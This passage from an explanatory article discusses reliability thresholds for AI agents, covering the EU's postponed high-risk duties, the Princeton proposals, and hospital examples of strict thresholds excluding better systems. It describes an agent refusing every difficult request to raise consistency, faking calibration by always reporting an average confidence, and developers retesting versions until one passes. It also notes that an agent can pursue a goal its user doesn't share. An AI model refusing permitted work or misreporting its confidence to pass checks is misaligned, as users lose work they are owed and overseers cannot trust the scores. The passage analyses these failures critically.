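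These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as recruitment. For AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready.

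### Should agents have to pass a reliability threshold?

The Princeton researchers want organisations to require minimum scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety before an agent moves from testing to real work. The minimums would depend on the use, so a chatbot that handles payments would need higher consistency and safety than an internal research assistant. The researchers also want organisations to retest agents regularly.

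They also recommend incident reports modelled on aviation's anonymous reporting system, each identifying which part of reliability failed. They want NIST to standardise the tests and publish guidance for different uses. They follow the example of an industrial safety standard that sets the permitted failure probability according to the harm a failure would cause.

Such requirements would make an agent's rare but terrible failures harder to overlook than they are with a single accuracy figure. They would also give companies a reason to measure what they now often ignore. But Rabanser and colleagues themselves warn that developers could improve the scores without fixing the underlying failures.

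Some of the scores are easy to game. A developer could raise an agent's consistency by having it refuse every difficult request. They could raise its calibration by having it always report its average success rate as its confidence. A threshold would therefore also need to cover accuracy and discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend tests that generate new tasks, which would make it harder to train an agent on the answers.

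A company can also get an unreliable agent through a test by trying repeatedly. Suppose the rule is 300 trials without a serious violation. An agent that commits one in 1% of trials has only a 5% chance of passing. But if the company tests 14 slightly different versions with that same violation rate, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass. A regulator would therefore need to know about the failed attempts as well as any that passed.

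Good scores can give false assurance even if nobody cheats. Rabanser and colleagues stress that such scores are necessary but not sufficient for deployment, and that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing a goal its user doesn't share. A manager who sees that an agent has passed may still remove the human review that made it safe.

A strict reliability threshold can do harm by excluding a system that is better than the alternative. Suppose a hospital's staff send 4% of patients to the wrong level of care, and an AI system would send 2%. A rule requiring 99.9% accuracy would exclude the system. If the hospital sees 100,000 patients a year, it would make 2,000 more mistakes each year than it would with the system.

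A rule that allowed harmful recommendations in at most 1% of visits would have kept the AI tool out of the Kenyan clinics, even though clinicians made fewer errors with it than without it. But the clinicians could reject its advice, so this result doesn't justify letting the tool treat patients alone.

Outperforming people on average isn't always enough to justify deploying an AI system. The system may harm patients whom the staff would have treated correctly, and one flaw can affect every hospital that uses it, whereas different doctors tend to make different mistakes. Companies may also compare their system with an unusually poor human alternative, or with nobody doing the job when a person could have done it.

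A hospital can test a system against its own staff instead of requiring it to be nearly perfect. It would need about 1,140 patients in each group, which is feasible for a large hospital, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 4% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. It would also need a separate limit on the most serious harm, because a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a one-in-three chance of not occurring in a group of 1,140.
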